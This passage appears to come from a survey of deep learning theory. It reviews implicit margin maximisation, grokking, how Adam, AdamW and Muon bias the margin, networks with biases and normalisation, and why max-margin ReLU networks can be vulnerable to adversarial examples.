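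These theorems explain which features a network learns, but they assume that it trains on every possible input, which leaves no unseen inputs for measuring test accuracy. For modular addition, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a bound on test error that depends on the normalised margin. It combines this bound with Lyu and Li's theorem to argue that gradient descent eventually generalises if it has enough data. Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees that the margin rises, but not that it reaches its maximum, so the strength of the conclusion depends on the margin that training reaches. While the network still behaves like a kernel method, it cannot generalise unless it trains on a constant fraction of all the sums.

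### A task that needs d examples instead of d²

Wei and colleagues constructed a task on which this difference between networks and kernels can be proved. Each input has d coordinates. The first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) in the positive class, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) in the negative class. The other d − 2 coordinates are each randomly 1 or −1, independently of the label.

Four ReLU units are enough to classify every input:

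ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|.

The result is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Each unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight of size 1, so the squared norm is 8 and the normalised margin is 1/8, whatever the value of d. The inputs have length about √d, so a margin bound like those described earlier limits the test error to a constant times √(d/n). The number of examples needed for a given error therefore grows in proportion to d. This holds for the global minimum of the penalised loss when λ is very small.

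The comparison is with the neural tangent kernel, the linear model that a very wide network approximates in lazy training. Its features come from random hidden units, each of which mixes all d coordinates. The label here equals x₁² − x₂², which uses only two of the roughly d²/2 products of two coordinates, and a kernel built from random directions does not favour those two. Wei and colleagues proved that with up to d² examples, every predictor built from this kernel on the training data has error above a fixed constant. For d = 1,000, the network needs some multiple of a thousand examples, while the kernel needs on the order of a million.

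The kernel represents training with fixed features, so the result shows the value of learning them. Weight decay can encourage feature learning but is not always necessary, since a network that starts with small weights can change its features without it.

### Very wide networks

Wei and colleagues also observed that widening a network cannot reduce its largest possible normalised margin, since the extra units can have zero weights. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied the limit of infinitely many hidden units, without weight decay. They proved that gradient flow reaches the global maximum of the margin, not just a KKT point, if the hidden units initially point in every direction and training converges in direction. For any direction that could enlarge the margin, some unit already points that way and can grow, so training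 avoids traps like the one with two hidden units in the previous section.

Chizat and Bach measured the margin relative to the function's variation norm. Up to a constant factor, this norm is the smallest total of |a|·‖w‖ over all ways of building the function from hidden units, where w is a unit's input weights and a is its output weight. Weight decay produces the same L1 penalty in a two-layer network. If training adjusts only the output layer, the result is instead the max-margin solution for a kernel, whose norm is based on squares.

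The variation norm helps when the classes differ in only a few dimensions. Suppose that after a projection to r dimensions, points of opposite classes are still at least Δ apart, and that all inputs have length at most R. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the test error is then at most about

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n.

The same bound holds for the kernel solution, with r replaced by the full dimension d. If r = 2, d = 15 and R/Δ = 10, the numerator is about 300 for the network and a billion for the kernel. The kernel's figure is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that the kernel does badly, but Wei and colleagues proved that it does on their own task.

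In experiments with 1,000 ReLU units, training both layers gave a lower test error, averaged over 20 runs, than training only the output layer. The first two coordinates placed the inputs in a 3 × 3 grid of clusters with randomly assigned classes, and the remaining coordinates were noise. The theorem assumes that training converges and does not estimate how long this takes. It fully covers units that square the output of ReLU, but Chizat and Bach could extend it to ReLU itself only under assumptions that they consider too strong.

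### From a kernel solution to a max-margin one

One of Chizat and Bach's networks started with very large weights. It first approached the max-margin solution of its tangent kernel, and only later the max-margin solution for the variation norm. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that weight decay can make this change sudden.

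They analysed gradient flow on homogeneous networks whose starting weights are a large number α times a fixed vector, chosen so that all outputs start at zero. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights while their direction hardly changes:

θ(t) ≈ αe^(−λt) · (starting vector).

As long as αe^(−λt) is large, training is lazy and the network computes the kernel solution. The lazy phase ends when αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, at time

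t ≈ (log α)/λ.

With α = 100, λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the change comes at about 460,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the weights come close to a KKT point of the max-margin problem, or of the corresponding smallest-norm problem in regression. As α grows, the change takes up a smaller fraction of the training time, so it looks sudden.

The formula closely resembles *Omnigrok*'s, but it depends on the scale at which the network can no longer fit its data without changing its features, rather than on a special radius at which networks generalise. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' explanation of grokking.

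Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on a linear classifier in which each weight w is written as u² − v², with its own u and v. The smallest u² + v² that produces w is |w|, so weight decay again acts as an L1 penalty. The kernel solution instead has the largest margin relative to the Euclidean norm. The table shows the results for two such classifiers and a matrix completion task.

| Task | Kernel solution, reached first | Solution after the change |
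|---|---|---|
| Label depends on 3 of 100,000 coordinates, 256 examples | Fits the examples but does not generalise | 100% test accuracy |
| Wide gap between the classes along a random direction, 32 examples | 100% test accuracy | Nearly 50% test accuracy |
| 97 × 97 multiplication table, 5% of entries known | Fills the unknown entries with 0 | Low test error |

In the first task, standard bounds suggest that the kernel solution needs on the order of 300,000 examples and the L1 solution on the order of 100, so 256 examples should be enough only for the L1 solution. Lyu and colleagues call the second result "misgrokking". The true weight vector in that task has non-zero values in nearly all coordinates, so a preference for few non-zero weights leads the classifier away from it. Late training increases the normalised margin in both tasks, but this improves test accuracy only if the true rule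 has a large margin for the chosen architecture.

The theorem requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLU, but Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the sums modulo 97. With weight decay, the network fitted the training data within a million steps and suddenly generalised after roughly ten times as many. Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed generalisation further, while too much decay eventually destroyed the training accuracy. Without any decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but gradually.

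### Mislabelled examples and ordinary data

Most results that link the margin to particular features or to test accuracy concern networks with one hidden layer, on tasks with an exact rule and correct labels. No comparable theorem identifies the max-margin features for photographs or text. Datasets of photographs or text are also likely to contain some wrong labels, and the max-margin solution has to fit those too, because it must have a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

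Weight decay of a fixed strength has no such requirement. Suppose that one of 1,000 examples is mislabelled and that a network following the true rule has a margin of −2 on it. Fitting this example with a margin of 2 would lower the average loss by 0.002. If this takes an extra squared norm of 10, it adds 5λ to the penalty. With λ = 0.001, the penalty rises by 0.005, so fitting the wrong label increases the total of loss and penalty. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty rises by 0.0005, so fitting it reduces the total. As λ goes to zero, fitting the wrong label always ends up reducing the total, and the solution approaches the max-margin one.

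This gives weight decay a role that margin maximisation cannot fill and agrees with Krogh and Hertz's result that the best λ increases with the noise in the targets. At ordinary strengths, though, decay often does not prevent memorisation. Most of Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels even with decay. Fitting wrong labels is also not always harmful. Morwani and colleagues cite work by Frei and colleagues on max-margin solutions that overfit without losing accuracy, and a later section discusses clustered data on which networks generalise well.

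*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui et al., 2026) gives a limit for noisy labels, comparing all networks at a weight norm of 1. If no network of the given design can have an expected loss below σ² on new data, then any such network with a training loss of at most σ²/2 has an expected loss at least σ²/2 higher than its training loss. This limits how much the training loss can reveal about the loss on new data, but it does not show that the network makes more classification errors.

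Ma and colleagues' main theorem covers networks that do not fit the noise this closely. It relies on algorithmic stability, the idea that if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained network, its training loss is a good guide to its loss on new data. Earlier proofs of this kind usually required the learning rate to fall as 1/t, which makes training very slow. For networks with L = 3, the theorem allows the learning rate to fall more slowly, as 1/√t. A step with learning rate η changes the direction of the weights by an amount proportional to η‖θ‖. In their set-up, noise keeps the loss above zero, which steadily shrinks the norm ‖θ‖, so the changes in direction still fall as 1/t.

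The theorem adds little to the case for large margins. Its loss is zero for every correctly classified example, however small the margin, and it assumes that the training loss never falls below σ²/2, which rules out the perfectly fitted networks of Lyu and Li's theorem. The guarantee also weakens quickly as training continues, and the number of passes over n examples must stay well below n^(1/m), where m depends on the noise and on the smoothness of the loss. With the constants from the paper's worked example, m is at least about 34, so for 50,000 examples the limit is at most about 1.4 passes.

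## Which optimisers and architectures the max-margin result covers

Lyu and Li's theorem concerns gradient descent on networks without biases. Developers of language models mostly use AdamW, and some use Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices. Nearly all modern networks also have biases, skip connections or normalisation layers. Changing the optimiser can change the norm relative to which the margin grows, and changing the architecture can leave some weights out of that norm. The choice of norm also matters for weight decay, because the arguments about small norms and efficient circuits assume the Euclidean norm.

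### Each steepest-descent method has its own margin

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Measuring length differently gives a different method. If a step's length is the size of its largest coordinate, the best step is that of sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, each in whichever direction lowers the loss. If the length is the sum of the coordinates' sizes, the best step is that of coordinate descent, which changes only the parameter with the largest gradient.

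Suppose a linear classifier starts from zero weights and has one training example, at (2, 1) in the positive class. The negative gradient of the loss always points along (2, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights in that direction, while sign descent moves them along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). The table shows the example's score divided by each of the three norms.

| Method | Direction of the weights | Score / Euclidean norm | Score / largest coordinate | Score / sum of sizes |
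|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each method finds the direction with the largest margin under its own norm, and their boundaries differ. Gradient descent puts a new input at (1, −1.5) in the positive class, since 2 − 1.5 is above zero, while sign descent puts it in the negative class. With more training examples, the methods reach their directions only gradually.

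Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended this to homogeneous networks with a proof shorter than Lyu and Li's. Let ρ be the norm of the weights and s their speed, both in the method's own norm, and let ℓ be the total exponential loss. The step size is such that s equals the fastest rate at which the loss can fall per unit of distance, so the loss falls at rate s². Moving straight outwards along θ cannot lower the loss faster than the steepest direction does. Together with homogeneity, this gives

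L · ℓ · log(1/ℓ) ≤ −θ·∇ℓ ≤ ρs.

The relative growth rate of log(1/ℓ), the numerator of the smoothed margin, is therefore

s² / (ℓ log(1/ℓ)) ≥ Ls/ρ.

The norm ρ grows at a rate of at most s, so the denominator ρ^L grows at a relative rate of at most Ls/ρ, and the smoothed margin never falls. The argument holds only if the optimiser and the margin use the same norm, so it does not imply that gradient descent raises the largest-coordinate margin.

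The theorem allows ReLU and any norm, but it requires infinitely small steps and a total loss below 1 at some point in training. Under these conditions, any direction that training approaches is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for that norm. An earlier version proved only a weaker property for sign and coordinate descent. Tsilivis and colleagues strengthened that result in the version they published in 2026.

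They also tested whether these margins explain test accuracy. They trained small ReLU networks to imitate a teacher network with few non-zero weights, a task that suits coordinate descent. Coordinate descent produced more accurate networks. But when they used gradient descent until the network fitted its data and then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy hardly improved. Most of the advantage must therefore have arisen before the network separated the data, a phase that the theorem does not describe.

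### What Adam maximises

Besides the averaged gradient m and the typical gradient size √v, Adam's full update contains a small constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero:

θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε).

Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.001. Then ε is negligible, both parameters move by about η, and Adam acts like sign descent. If the gradients shrink to 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹², ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update, and the steps are about 0.001η and 0.0001η, proportional to the gradients as in gradient descent.

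Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam without momentum approaches KKT points of the Euclidean max-margin problem when ε is positive. They found that AdaGrad instead minimises a norm that depends on the starting weights, because its divisors include all past squared gradients from the start of training rather than an average of recent ones.

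Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, argue that ε is typically negligible throughout real training. They cite Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), who left ε out and proved that Adam maximises the largest-coordinate margin in linear models. Tsilivis and colleagues observed both effects in a two-layer network trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. After the network had learned the task, Adam first raised the largest-coordinate margin, then slowly lowered it while raising the Euclidean margin. The second phase appeared only at losses below 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing.

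Gronich and Vardi extended the largest-coordinate result to smooth homogeneous networks, which include networks with squared ReLU but not ordinary ReLU. They assume that the weights converge in direction and that the limiting direction has a positive margin. The learning rate must also fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−2/3) for three layers, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. With such small steps, the gradient hardly changes over the steps that Adam averages, so m/√v is close to 1 or −1 for every parameter with a substantial gradient.

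Many training runs keep the learning rate constant or lower it more slowly than this. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), Gronich and Vardi showed that the schedule changes the result. The table applies their conditions to a three-layer network, with ε = 0.

| Learning rate | Margin that Adam enlarges | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Falls faster than t^(−0.67) | Largest-coordinate | Smooth network whose weights converge in direction |
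| Falls at a rate from t^(−0.67) to t^(−0.17) | Largest-coordinate | The gradient converges in direction, with no coordinate vanishing |
| Falls more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | Euclidean, with a separate weighting of each parameter that depends on the run | Loss goes to zero and the normalised margin stays above some positive value |

The last row holds because v can only decay slowly. With the usual setting, v keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so √v can shrink by at most about 0.05% per step. If the learning rate is high enough, the gradients shrink slightly faster than that, and v mostly reflects old gradients. The ratios between the parameters' divisors then settle at fixed values, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a different learning rate for each parameter, set by the run's history.

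Gronich and Vardi prove that no fixed norm can describe this behaviour. In a linear network with one unit per hidden layer, trained on two fixed examples, they show that changing only the starting weights can move the final direction continuously over a whole region. For wider linear networks, they rule out every convex measure of size, including every squared norm.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 handwritten digits. With ε = 0 and very small starting weights, the largest-coordinate margin was greatest when the learning rate fell fastest, and it was small and decreasing when the rate was constant or nearly constant. With standard starting weights, setting ε to 10⁻⁸ made little difference for most of training. The theorems therefore give different results mainly because they describe different limits, and an ordinary run may end before it reaches any of those limits.

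### AdamW limits the largest weight

With weight decay, the weights need not grow forever. At each step, AdamW subtracts ηλθ from the weights as well as applying Adam's update. If Adam's update moves a weight by the full η in the same direction at every step, the weight stops growing when ηλ|θ| = η, or |θ| = 1/λ. This limit is 10 for λ = 0.1 and 1 for λ = 1. Gradients that keep changing sign give smaller average updates, so most weights may stay well below this limit.

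According to Gronich and Vardi, Xie and Li (2024) proved a general result for smooth models and losses. The points AdamW approaches satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the training loss with a limit on the largest absolute value of any weight. AdamW's decay therefore does not act like a squared-norm penalty, even though it shrinks all weights by the same fraction.

This can reverse the preference for few active units. In the earlier example, one hidden unit contributed 1 per unit of strength and the other 0.8, and the squared penalty removed the weaker one. If only the largest weight counts, producing an output of 1 requires weights of 1 with the stronger unit alone but only 0.75 with both units used fully, so the limit favours spreading the function over both.

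The theory of circuit efficiency also uses the Euclidean norm to measure the size of the weights, yet Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with λ = 1 in their grokking experiments. The general rule may still need smaller weights than memorisation under the largest-coordinate norm, but the toy model of Varma and colleagues does not establish that.

### When Muon keeps its spectral bias

Muon averages recent gradients for each weight matrix and, in its idealised form, sets all the non-zero singular values of that average to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm. Gronich and Vardi proved that idealised Muon approaches KKT points of the max-margin problem in which the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The conditions on the network and learning rate are nearly the same as for Adam. In their experiments with two-layer networks on handwritten digits, Muon reached the largest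 margin for this norm. The spectral norm counts only the largest singular value, so this bias does not favour low rank as a nuclear-norm penalty does.

Exact singular values take a lot of computation, so the usual implementation approximates this operation. It divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε = 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times to bring them towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) showed that this approximation changes the long-run result for linear classifiers on separable data. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the singular values entering the polynomial are so close to zero that each application multiplies them by 3.44, or by about 485 over all five. The update is then proportional to the gradient, and with a small enough constant learning rate Muon ends at the Euclidean max-margin solution.

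The example at (2, 1) also illustrates this if we read its coordinates as the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix. The ratio of the two diagonal weights is 1 under exact Muon and 2 under gradient descent. Under practical Muon with a positive ε, the ratio also approaches 2. With ε = 0 and five rounds of the standard polynomial, it lies between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither solution and gives the stronger input the smaller weight.

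Wu and colleagues could restore the spectral bias by switching to a cubic polynomial and increasing the number of rounds as training proceeds. Their formula requires 35 rounds at step 1,000 and 69 at step 1,000,000, and a learning rate that falls as 1/t. For the standard polynomial, their proof also requires ε to vary randomly in proportion to the gradient. All these results concern linear models and gradients over the full dataset, so they do not show which bias Muon has when training a language model.

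### Biases, skip connections and normalisation

A two-layer network with biases computes

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Doubling every parameter multiplies the first term by 4 but b₂ only by 2, so the network is not homogeneous. A skip connection also breaks homogeneity, because the input it adds does not grow with the weights. Normalisation layers break it too, because doubling the weights just before them leaves the output unchanged.

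Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, allowed different parameters to scale at different rates. A network is quasi-homogeneous if multiplying every parameter by c raised to the power of its rate multiplies the output by c. In the network above, b₂ has rate 1 and the other parameters have rate 1/2. With normalisation before the output layer, the output layer has rate 1 and all earlier weights can have rate 0.

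The theorem covers gradient flow after the network has separated its data. It also assumes that the parameters converge when rescaled by these rates, and that the network cannot separate the data without its highest-rate parameters. Under these conditions, training approaches a KKT point of a problem that minimises the norm of the highest-rate parameters alone. For ResNet-18, an image network with skip connections and batch normalisation, that norm includes only the last layer's weights and biases.

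Ignoring the other parameters can bring the boundary too close to the data. Kunin and colleagues considered two classes that fill balls of radius r, with centres at distance 1 from the origin in opposite directions. Their linear classifier used a single parameter for some coordinates and a product of several parameters for each of the others. The single parameters have the highest rate, so training keeps them small and the classifier relies on the other coordinates. When the component of each centre along those other coordinates has length 0.5 and r = 0.6, the trained boundary is 0.30 from the balls, compared with 0.40 for a homogeneous classifier. Reducing r to 0.51 makes the task easier, but the distance falls to 0.15, while the homogeneous classifier's distance rises to 0.49.

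If r is 0.5 or less, the other coordinates are enough to separate the classes and the theorem no longer applies. In simulations, training then discarded the highest-rate parameters and minimised those with the next-highest rate. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that this happens in general, in which case a two-layer network that does not need its output bias would behave like a homogeneous one.

For networks with normalisation before the output layer, they also derived neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues had observed in image classifiers. If the earlier layers are flexible enough, the best solution gives all training examples of a class identical final features and spaces the classes evenly. Training may stop at a worse KKT point, and the result does not establish where the features of new examples will lie.

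Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, instead define a network as near-homogeneous of order M if its departure from exact homogeneity grows no faster than ‖θ‖ to the power M − 1, and its output and gradient satisfy similar limits. The two-layer network with biases meets this definition with M = 2, because its departure is just the size of b₂. The definition also covers many networks with skip connections or non-homogeneous activation functions. Normalisation layers do not seem to fit, because the gradient for the weights before them can become arbitrarily large as those weights shrink.

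Cai and colleagues' result requires stricter separation than Lyu and Li's. Lyu and Li need a total exponential loss below 1, but the two-layer network with biases needs one below e^(−‖θ‖), which is 0.000045 for a weight norm of 10. Once this requirement is met, a corrected version of the smoothed margin rises, and the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of a max-margin problem. Cai and colleagues define that problem using the homogeneous function that remains when the weights become very large. In the two-layer example, the output bias drops out of this function, which agrees with Kunin and colleagues' conjecture. The results also hold for gradient descent with large steps, under further technical conditions.

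Both extensions concern gradient flow or gradient descent, and Gronich and Vardi list Adam on non-homogeneous networks as an open problem. A transformer with normalisation before a separate output layer would meet the definition of quasi-homogeneity, but the max-margin theorems still would not cover it if it were trained for a single pass over its data. They all describe what happens after a network has separated a fixed training set, and a language model that sees each text once never reaches that stage. If the same words continue with "blue" in 70% of documents and "clear" in 30%, no model can give both continuations a positive margin. The loss is lowest when the logit for "blue" exceeds the logit for "clear" by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Fitting such data does not require the weights to grow without limit, so the mechanism that enlarges the margin never starts.

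## Whether a large margin protects against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The input margin, the distance an input must move before the predicted class changes, measures how well a network resists such changes. Gradient descent tends to enlarge the normalised margin, which for linear classifiers also enlarges the input margin. For networks with a hidden layer, however, theorists have found datasets on which a preference for large normalised margins leads to networks that are vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though robust networks exist.

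### From the normalised margin to the input margin

In a linear classifier with weight vector w and output margin q, the score changes at the same rate everywhere, so the normalised margin q/‖w‖ is also the input margin, as in the earlier logistic regression example.

A network's Lipschitz constant, K, is the most its score can change per unit of distance between inputs. An example with an output margin of q is therefore safe up to a distance of q/K, and possibly much further, because the score may change more slowly near that example. For a fully connected ReLU network without biases, K is at most ‖θ‖ to the power L, so the normalised margin is a lower bound on the input margin, as Lyu and Li point out. For other architectures, the lower bound is the normalised margin divided by a further Lipschitz constant.

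This lower bound can be too small to be useful. The largest normalised margin in Lyu and Li's long training run on handwritten digits was 0.00118. In a fully connected network, the guaranteed distance would then be at most about 0.001. If each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one of its 256 grey levels moves the image further than that.

Lyu and Li nevertheless report "noticeable improvements" in robustness to Euclidean perturbations after longer training, on both training and test images. This agrees with the argument that a larger margin protects against adversarial examples, but it does not show that the larger normalised margin caused the improvement. Longer training also changes the network in other ways, and the margin guarantees robustness only to tiny perturbations.

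### Two networks that fit the same examples

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the two margins favour opposite solutions. Suppose the inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and the training set has 3,300 examples, half in each class. Each example has length √d = 100 and is orthogonal to the others.

Two ReLU networks fit these examples. Each has one hidden unit per example x, with an outgoing weight of 1 or −1, depending on the class. In one network, the unit's incoming weights are 2x/d and its bias is −1. In the other, the incoming weights are x/d and there is no bias. Both networks give every example an output margin of 1. The squared norms in the table are the smallest possible after balancing the two layers.

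| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a unit from its own example | 1 | 1 |
| Input to a unit from any other example | −1 | 0 |
| Squared weight norm | 6,601 | 66 |
| Normalised margin | 0.00015 | 0.015 |
| Input margin | 50 | 2.5 |

The network without biases has 100 times the normalised margin of the network with biases, but only one twentieth of the input margin. Without biases, every example lies exactly on the threshold of the 1,650 units that belong to the other class, so a small step can activate all of them at once, and their small contributions add up. With a bias of −1, an example has to move a distance of 50 before it activates any of them.

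A perturbation of length 2.5 changes a typical coordinate by only about 2.5% of its size. The biases that protect a network against such perturbations add a lot to the weight norm, so weight decay would favour the fragile network too.

### One perturbation for every example

Vardi and colleagues proved that this fragility is general for nearly orthogonal data. Let m be the number of training examples and p the largest inner product between two of them, ignoring its sign. They assume that all inputs have length √d, that each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples, and that

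m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

For nearly orthogonal inputs, a two-layer ReLU network with at least m hidden units can fit the data and resist every perturbation shorter than about √d/4. Yet at every KKT point of the max-margin problem, a single vector z, no longer than a constant times √(d/m), can reverse the prediction for every training example. Subtracting z from a positive example lowers its score from 1 to −1 or below, and adding z to a negative example raises its score from −1 to 1 or above. Once gradient flow has separated the data, it approaches a KKT point, so it ends at a network vulnerable to these small perturbations, whatever the width and starting weights.

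The vector z is a small multiple of the sum of all positive examples minus the sum of all negative ones. This works because, at a KKT point, the incoming weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training examples. If the unit's outgoing weight is positive, positive examples enter the sum with a plus sign and negative ones with a minus sign. If the outgoing weight is negative, the signs are reversed. When the examples are nearly orthogonal, subtracting z therefore lowers the input to every unit that raises the score and increases the input to every unit that lowers it.

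Some of the units that lower the score may be inactive at first. The proof uses one part of z to bring them to their thresholds and the rest to make them reduce the score by at least 2. The sum of m orthogonal examples has length √(md), but their effects on the score add up, so scaling the sum by a factor of order 1/m is enough. The length of z is therefore of order √(md)/m = √(d/m).

For d = 10,000 and m = 3,300, √(d/m) is 1.7. With exactly orthogonal examples and equal classes, the constants in the proof give z a length of about 8.7, five times this value. The general theorem guarantees that a robust network can resist perturbations of up to 25. (The paper's looser general formula for z gives almost 90 here, which would show no contrast.)

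Researchers had already observed universal perturbations, which change a network's predictions for many inputs, and transferable ones, which work on several separately trained networks. Both follow from the theorem, because the direction of z depends only on the training set. The same perturbation therefore changes the prediction for every example in every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach.

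The theorem does not cover weight decay, but part of its argument still applies. When training with weight decay converges, λθ equals the negative loss gradient, so the incoming weights are again sums of examples with the same pattern of signs. Subtracting z therefore still pushes every hidden unit in the harmful direction. But the limit on the length of z also relies on equal output margins, so it would need a separate proof.

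The assumption on m is very restrictive for data that are not exactly orthogonal. Random inputs with 10,000 coordinates typically have inner products of around 100, and the largest among a few dozen pairs is well above that. The assumption then allows only about a dozen training examples. With so few, the formula in the proof gives a perturbation longer than the inputs. The theorem can also apply to larger datasets if only a small, nearly orthogonal subset attains the smallest margin, but this is hard to know before training.

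The experiments suggest the effect extends much further. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels, with d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples, about 32,000 at the largest d. They increased the learning rate during training and continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. In every setting, a single perturbation much shorter than √d reversed the predictions for all examples whose output margins were within 10% of the smallest, which were at least 92% of the training examples. With d examples, varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed how long the perturbation had to be.

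These networks had memorised random labels, so the experiments do not test whether a network that has learned a real pattern is equally fragile. The known robust solution needs one hidden unit per example, and the networks in the experiment that varied the number of examples had 1,000. The theory therefore does not guarantee that a robust network of the same width existed for runs with more than 1,000 examples.

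### Good accuracy and poor robustness on clustered data

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new inputs and to data with a pattern that a network can learn. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label and a centre of length √d. Each example is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, σ must be at most 1, and k must not be too large.

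Given n ≥ k(ln d)² training examples, they proved for large enough d that, with high probability, every KKT point of the max-margin problem classifies nearly all new examples correctly. This number of examples is close to the minimum, since no method can learn the label of a cluster it has never seen. The width of the network does not matter, so even a network with far more parameters than examples does not overfit harmfully here. (The theorem also sets a very large upper limit on n, because enough examples would eventually include points so far from their centres that they act like wrong labels.)

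The same networks are fragile if there are many clusters and each class has a fixed share of them. Adding a signed sum of the cluster centres, with length at most a constant times √(d/k), changes the predictions for nearly all new examples. A robust network also exists. It has one hidden unit for each cluster, with a bias that keeps that unit inactive for examples from other clusters. With high probability, changing this network's prediction for a new example takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

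A linear classifier helps to explain both halves of the result. If its weight vector is the signed sum of the cluster centres, it classifies nearly every example correctly. But its score depends on the directions of all k centres, so a perturbation can combine small changes along all of them. If the centres are orthogonal, each is only √(d/k) from the decision boundary. Frei and colleagues showed that the trained ReLU network is sensitive to the same combination of directions, even though it is not linear. Near each example, the robust network responds only to the direction of that example's cluster.

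The theorem needs very high dimensions. With a million coordinates, orthogonal centres and σ = 0.001, its conditions allow about 1,770 clusters and require about 340,000 training examples. The perturbation is then at most a constant times 24 long, while the robust network withstands perturbations of length 125. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would withstand about 700, half the distance between two centres. With only 10,000 coordinates and noise of the same total size, the conditions allow 26 clusters. The perturbation is then at most a constant times 20 long and the robust network withstands 12.5, so the theorem establishes no gap.

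The result still shows that what makes a network accurate doesn't always make it robust. The bias towards KKT points is enough for good accuracy on these data, but it also makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples than it needs to be.

### Averaged features and a different activation

One explanation for this fragility is that ReLU networks combine the clusters of a class into a single feature. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes this averaging as an implicit bias of gradient descent that leads to non-robustness. It uses data much like those of Frei and colleagues, with orthogonal cluster centres of length √d and Gaussian noise.

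Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, reached a similar diagnosis and proposed a remedy. They replaced ReLU with a polynomial version, in which a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a contributes

a · ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU unit without a bias. A larger p weakens the unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from w. The network remains homogeneous with L = 2 for every p, so a theory of normalised margins still applies.

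To calculate the effect on the weight norm, suppose that one class contains four clusters whose centres are orthogonal and have length 1. A single unit pointing in their average direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each centre. Alternatively, four units can each point at a different centre. The table gives the smallest penalty, leaving out λ, at which each solution gives every centre a score of 1.

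| Exponent p | One averaged unit | Four separate units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

With ReLU, averaging halves the penalty, so weight decay favours the averaged feature. With p = 3, the averaged unit responds so weakly that its penalty is twice that of the separate units, so weight decay favours the separate units instead.

Averaging cannot be the only cause of fragility, because the bias-free network in the earlier table had a separate unit for each example and a short perturbation could still change its prediction. Suppose that a positive example has a score of 1, that the other class has 100 clusters with a separate unit for each, and that a perturbation of length 0.5 points equally towards all of them. Each of the 100 units then receives an input of 0.05. With ReLU, they lower the score by 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is enough to change the prediction.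 With p = 3, they lower it by only 100 × 0.05³ = 0.0125. The higher power therefore also protects the network by suppressing many small responses that would otherwise add up.

Min and Vidal proved that with K clusters and little noise, a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters, causes the averaged ReLU classifier to misclassify. The classifier with separate units and p of at least 2 withstands almost any perturbation shorter than 0.71, half the distance between two cluster centres.

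They proved this for classifiers that they constructed themselves. In the 2024 paper, they only conjectured that gradient flow reaches these classifiers from very small starting weights. To support the conjecture, they proved for a simplified dataset that, early in training, ReLU units close to the average direction stay close to it, whereas units with p of at least 3 tend to move away from it. They also trained networks of 2,000 hidden units on data with ten clusters. The ReLU network learned the two class averages, and the network with p = 3 learned all ten centres. According to a later paper by Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow with the polynomial activation finds robust solutions on clustered data.

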